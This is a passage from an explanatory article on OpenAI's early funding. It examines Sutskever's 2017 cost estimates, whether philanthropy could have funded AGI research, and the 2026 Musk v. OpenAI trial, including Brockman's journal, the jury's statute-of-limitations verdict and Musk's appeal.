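The chatbot prediction was the most accurate. Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in the first half of 2020, and both could hold a fairly convincing conversation for a while. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed only as well as a middling contestant in programming competitions. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team.

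Sutskever was generally too optimistic about dates, most of all for robotics and anything else involving the physical world. OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in about 60% of attempts, and in only 20% for the hardest scrambles. The company later closed its robotics team.

The chip prediction matters most for the cost. Sutskever had expected chips to improve by a factor of 100,000 over five years, or tenfold a year. Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, the H100, did the calculations used in training about eight times as fast as its leading chip of 2017. Better software made up some of the difference. If the computing needed for a given result falls by half every eight months and chips improve by 40% a year, the cost of that result falls about fourfold a year, still well short of tenfold.

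Laboratories made up the rest by buying more chips and training models for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and the longest could last a year by around 2029. Sutskever had thought breakthroughs came from runs of 7 to 10 days.

Sutskever's $10 billion is still defensible as the cost of the last machine, but not of all the earlier ones that researchers needed to find out what to build. He wrote that AGI could "ultimately" be built for that much, and somebody may yet train the first AGI on a single cluster that costs less. His figure was also for hardware alone, while the money OpenAI pays Microsoft includes electricity, buildings and Microsoft's profit.

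## The dispute over whether donations could have been enough, 2024–2026

When Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in the spring of 2026, he and OpenAI disagreed about most of what had happened in 2017, but they agreed that the founders had worried about money. Musk's lawyers wrote in a pretrial filing that the founders had become concerned that AGI "would require more resources than a nonprofit could raise through charitable donations". OpenAI quoted the passage in a post in January 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed the same concern among the undisputed facts in her order sending the case to trial (reproduced by FindLaw).

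The founders could have been wrong, but OpenAI went further in its October 2025 motion, writing that by 2017 "it had become clear" that donations alone would not be enough. Musk could not easily deny this, because he had told Brockman and Sutskever in November 2017 that donors would run away from a $10 billion request. OpenAI had already used his own words against him less than a week after he first sued in February 2024, when it published emails in which he insisted that it raise billions (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024).

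At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI could have raised the capital from philanthropists. But Musk had rejected that idea at the time, in a conversation in which he also described himself as "very good at getting people to part with their money".

### How hard the founders tried

OpenAI mainly argued that its founders had asked for donations and not received enough. Altman testified that the roughly $50 million they raised fell far short of what they needed. Sutskever said that the search for donations had "reasonable success" but that the consensus was to become a for-profit, according to WIRED. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the court. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023 and now ran a competing laboratory, so he had little reason to help Altman, though he still owned billions of dollars' worth of OpenAI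 shares.

Molo had some evidence that the founders had not set an example for other donors. In 2015 Brockman emailed Marissa Mayer, then Yahoo's chief executive, to ask for a donation, and told her that Altman was giving $10 million and that he would give $100,000. Brockman admitted on the stand that he never gave the money, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI's President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) reports. In an earlier deposition he said he didn't believe Altman had given the $10 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Musk had complained in 2017 about "all these names on the website" who had contributed nothing. Those sums would not have closed a gap of billions, but someone considering a gift of $100 million would probably want to know what the founders had given.

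The timing also weakens OpenAI's argument a little, because the founders changed course before they could find out whether success in research would bring in donors. In his notes of 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that they wanted to see "the fundraising landscape", and guessed that it would be a "totally diff world" once OpenAI had succeeded with its robot hand and with 5v5. But Altman told Musk in April 2018 that OpenAI would sell equity. The 5v5 bot didn't beat good amateurs until that June, and the robot hand learned to turn a block that summer.

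Musk could have closed much of the gap alone. Brockman's notes describe Zilis asking how OpenAI would ever raise the billions as a nonprofit. He also wrote there that Musk was of course not going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wondered, "then why not?" Forbes put Musk's fortune at about $20 billion in early 2018, so paying for a $10 billion computer would have taken about half of it and required him to sell a lot of Tesla and SpaceX shares.

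### Stanford's $3 billion

Molo argued for philanthropy most directly when he cross-examined Altman on 12 May 2026, asking, "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" Altman pointed to the value of the charity's stake in OpenAI and said he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy, according to The Mendocino Voice.

Altman was surely right about the $200 billion, but his figure didn't answer Molo's question, which was whether donors could have paid for the computers. It was the value of some shares in 2026, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI one of the most valuable companies in the world, and nobody had needed that much money in 2018. The figure is a good answer to the claim that the charity ended up poorer.

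For that, it makes more sense to look at what OpenAI raised before it had a popular product. Microsoft committed $3 billion before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the same as Molo's figure. OpenAI had other investors too, so this is only a rough comparison, but a charity that could raise money like Stanford might have raised most of what it took to develop ChatGPT.

OpenAI could not raise money the way Stanford does, though. Stanford has more than 200,000 living graduates, a hospital, a football team and over a century of fundraising experience, and its donors can pay for anything from a scholarship to a cancer laboratory. In 2017 OpenAI had a few dozen employees and had built a bot that played a video game. Its donations in its best year came to about $50 million, a sixtieth of $3 billion.

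### What donors and governments have paid for science

Molo could have chosen a larger example from the same university, which raised $6.2 billion in a five-year campaign ending in 2011. The table compares that campaign with other large sums for research. The totals are rounded and not adjusted for inflation, and the last column shows each total divided by the number of years.

| Project | Who paid | Total | Average per year |
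|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's donations, 2016–2020 | Donors | $133 million | $27 million |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Mainly the US government | $3 billion | $230 million |
| Chan Zuckerberg pledge for disease research, 2016 | Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | $3 billion over ten years | $300 million |
| Large Hadron Collider, built 1998–2008 | Mainly European governments | $5 billion | $500 million |
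| James Webb Space Telescope, launched 2021 | Mainly the US government | $10 billion over about two decades | $500 million |
| Stanford's campaign, 2006–2011 | University donors | $6.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The telescope shows that spending $10 billion on one scientific machine is not absurd, and Sutskever had compared AI research with particle physics, where governments routinely pay for expensive accelerators. But he was in much more of a hurry than the astronomers, and spending $10 billion over four to eight years would require $1.25–2.5 billion a year, at least as much as Stanford raised for all its departments. The Zuckerberg pledge is probably the most relevant comparison, since it came from a technology fortune and funded research with no guaranteed result. A gift that size would have changed OpenAI's position completely, but at $300 million a year it would still have been far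 below the "billions per year" that Musk demanded in 2018.

Governments can spend faster when they are frightened enough. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $25 billion in 2018 prices, and the US government spent nearly all of it within four years. Altman had also used the Manhattan Project as a comparison in 2015. No charity has worked on that scale. OpenAI's expected computing bill for 2026 is about $50 billion, roughly twice NASA's annual budget. Donors could have paid for OpenAI only in its first few years, if at all.

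### The decision to race Google

These comparisons all rest on the assumption that OpenAI had to own some of the largest computers in the world. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers told the jury the restructuring was necessary to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Musk had likewise demanded billions a year so that OpenAI would stay relevant beside Google. Critics of the whole industry can accept both statements and still object that OpenAI did not have to enter the race.

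Some of them doubt that the founders entered it for humanity's sake. "It's power," Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance organisation, told Axios for *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of the software nonprofit Mozilla, thinks the trial underlined the need for alternatives to a handful of companies, and that people still have to choose whether AI becomes public infrastructure or a set of products that lock them in.

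One alternative was a shared laboratory. Writing in The New York Times in July 2017, the same month as Sutskever's $10 billion estimate, the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European organisation that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Governments would pay for it, and no company would own the results. Brockman's plan from that month also ended with a "government project", but only after OpenAI had become a for-profit.

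OpenAI could also have applied for time on public supercomputers. In June 2018 the US Department of Energy opened Summit, a machine in Tennessee with 27,648 GPUs, more than five times as many as Sutskever had wanted. Researchers can use such machines for free if they win a competition for time and publish their results, which would have suited a nonprofit that had promised to share its work. But Summit also served physicists, chemists and climate scientists, so a laboratory that wanted thousands of GPUs for ten months, as the Dota team later did, would have struggled to get them. In January 2023, when OpenAI was already negotiating for $10 billion from Microsoft, a US government task force proposed a shared resource specifically for AI researchers that would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

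OpenAI could also have worked on a smaller scale. Hao argues for this in *Empire of AI*, and her examples include Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for its language from recordings its community had volunteered. Cheap research could also matter a great deal to the rest of the field, as Google's transformer had shown. On its 2018 budget, OpenAI could have done plenty of such work, or studied how to make other laboratories' systems safe.

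Whether this would have been better depends mostly on what one thinks of the founders' fear that Google would build AGI first. They started OpenAI so that someone else would, and a small laboratory with excellent papers would not have achieved that. A public project might have, but only if governments had believed in AGI in 2018, when even Microsoft barely did. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, told the jury that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims before it invested. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told Hürriyet Daily News that people can build big things with nonprofit money alone, but that the uncertainty around AI made OpenAI a risky investment in its early years. Any funder would have faced that risk, but investors, unlike donors, could expect to get very rich if OpenAI succeeded.

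### How big the for-profit could be

Musk's legal case did not depend on donations being enough. He argued at trial that OpenAI could have a for-profit subsidiary to support the charity, but not one that overshadowed it. In a filing, his lawyers wrote that he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour.

OpenAI replied by publishing Brockman's notes of the September 2017 call from which the phrase came. In them, Musk says they have to work out how to "transition from non-profit" to something essentially philanthropic that is also a B-corp or C-corp. He adds that he would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form". The missing words change the meaning considerably, because Musk favoured moving away from a pure nonprofit. OpenAI goes too far in arguing that he agreed to exactly the structure it has now, since "in some form" could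 mean almost anything. But Musk also wanted most of the shares and control of the new company, and it is hard to see how the charity would have avoided being overshadowed.

The charity shrank after OpenAI moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit. According to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's order, the nonprofit would receive its residual share only after returns under the profit cap passed $250 billion. She found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap or the extent of the transfer, though Altman had sent him the draft terms in 2018 and the draft announcement in 2019.

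Samuel Brunson, a law professor specialising in nonprofits, was not convinced that any of this broke the law. He told Fortune (2026) that nonprofits may earn profits as long as they do not distribute them to shareholders, and that OpenAI's nonprofit still existed and kept the upside from its subsidiary. Microsoft and other investors also own shares in the subsidiary and so receive part of that upside, but OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026, almost 1,000 times the total donors had given it.

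### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers also tried to show that the founders had wanted a for-profit for a simpler reason than the cost of computers. Their best evidence was a journal that Brockman had typed on his laptop since 2010 to help him think through decisions. According to Cohen's Wall Street Journal article *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, Musk's side obtained hundreds of pages of the journal and made its existence public in January 2026. Brockman testified that he had written it for himself and that he was not ashamed of anything in it.

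The most quoted line is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo read it to the jury after Brockman had confirmed that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and asked why he had not given most of it to the charity. According to The Information, Musk's side contrasted Brockman's wealth with the founding documents, which stated that OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain. Brockman had acknowledged in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered".

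The judge's order dates Brockman's line to September 2017, during the negotiations over Musk's company. News reports give different dates. Sherwood News gives 21 August 2018, but the entry is about whether to accept Musk's terms, and Musk had left the board six months earlier. A few lines later in the entry, Brockman wrote that accepting the terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

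When he wrote the entry, Brockman was comparing a for-profit run by Musk with a future in which the founders raised capital without him. The entry is good evidence that he wanted to be rich and that this affected how he saw Musk's offer. It is much weaker evidence about donations, which he was not considering in the quoted lines.

Brockman's notes from 6 November are more relevant and include the lines that most damaged OpenAI. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. After meeting Musk, he wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

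In its January 2026 post, OpenAI said that Brockman and Sutskever were still considering Musk's demand that they formally commit to the nonprofit when Brockman wrote the line about a lie. By OpenAI's account, the line was a reason to refuse, and they did refuse. The notes fit that explanation, since Brockman was writing about what they could honestly tell Musk. According to the same notes, Sutskever felt that they should not push Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work.

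The context helps OpenAI less with the remark about Musk's story. In September, Brockman told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. Six weeks later, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He may have changed his mind, but he doesn't seem to have thought Musk knew.

A few days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit. Fortune joins this to a remark that a switch would mean "a very nasty fight", but the judge's order places that remark in the 6 November entry. On its own, the line about billions could refer to Brockman's personal wealth or to OpenAI's income.

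Brockman could want money for himself and still be right about the price of computers. But he and Sutskever had ranked a B-corp with suitable control above even a well-funded nonprofit, so the lack of donations cannot have been their only reason for wanting a company. Musk had financial motives too. According to OpenAI, he told the others in 2017 that he needed and deserved a majority of the shares and wanted to accumulate $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

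### The verdict and the appeal

The jury did not decide any of this. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members found that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

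The jury had to decide whether the harm Musk alleged took place before certain dates. The American Bazaar gives these as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates match the time limits for breach of charitable trust (three years) and unjust enrichment (two years), counted back from Musk's federal lawsuit of August 2024. The third count was presumably the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach, with its date counted back from his amended complaint that November.

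OpenAI had plenty of evidence that Musk knew enough by then. Altman had sent him the drafts, and Musk himself had said publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The judge said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

Because they stopped there, the jurors never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether the two men had unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not decide on Microsoft's role or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that the case had left open its central question of how freely a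 nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

Even a verdict on all those points might not have settled whether donations could have been enough. The jury could have found that OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk, or had never made him one, whether or not it needed billions that donors would not have given.

Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The Decoder reports that he had asked for up to $134 billion. Goldman (2026) gives the figure as $150 billion in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* and writes that he wanted the money to go to a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts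 rarely overturn a jury on those. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, from the University of Western Australia, predicts that the appeals court will confine itself to a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed.
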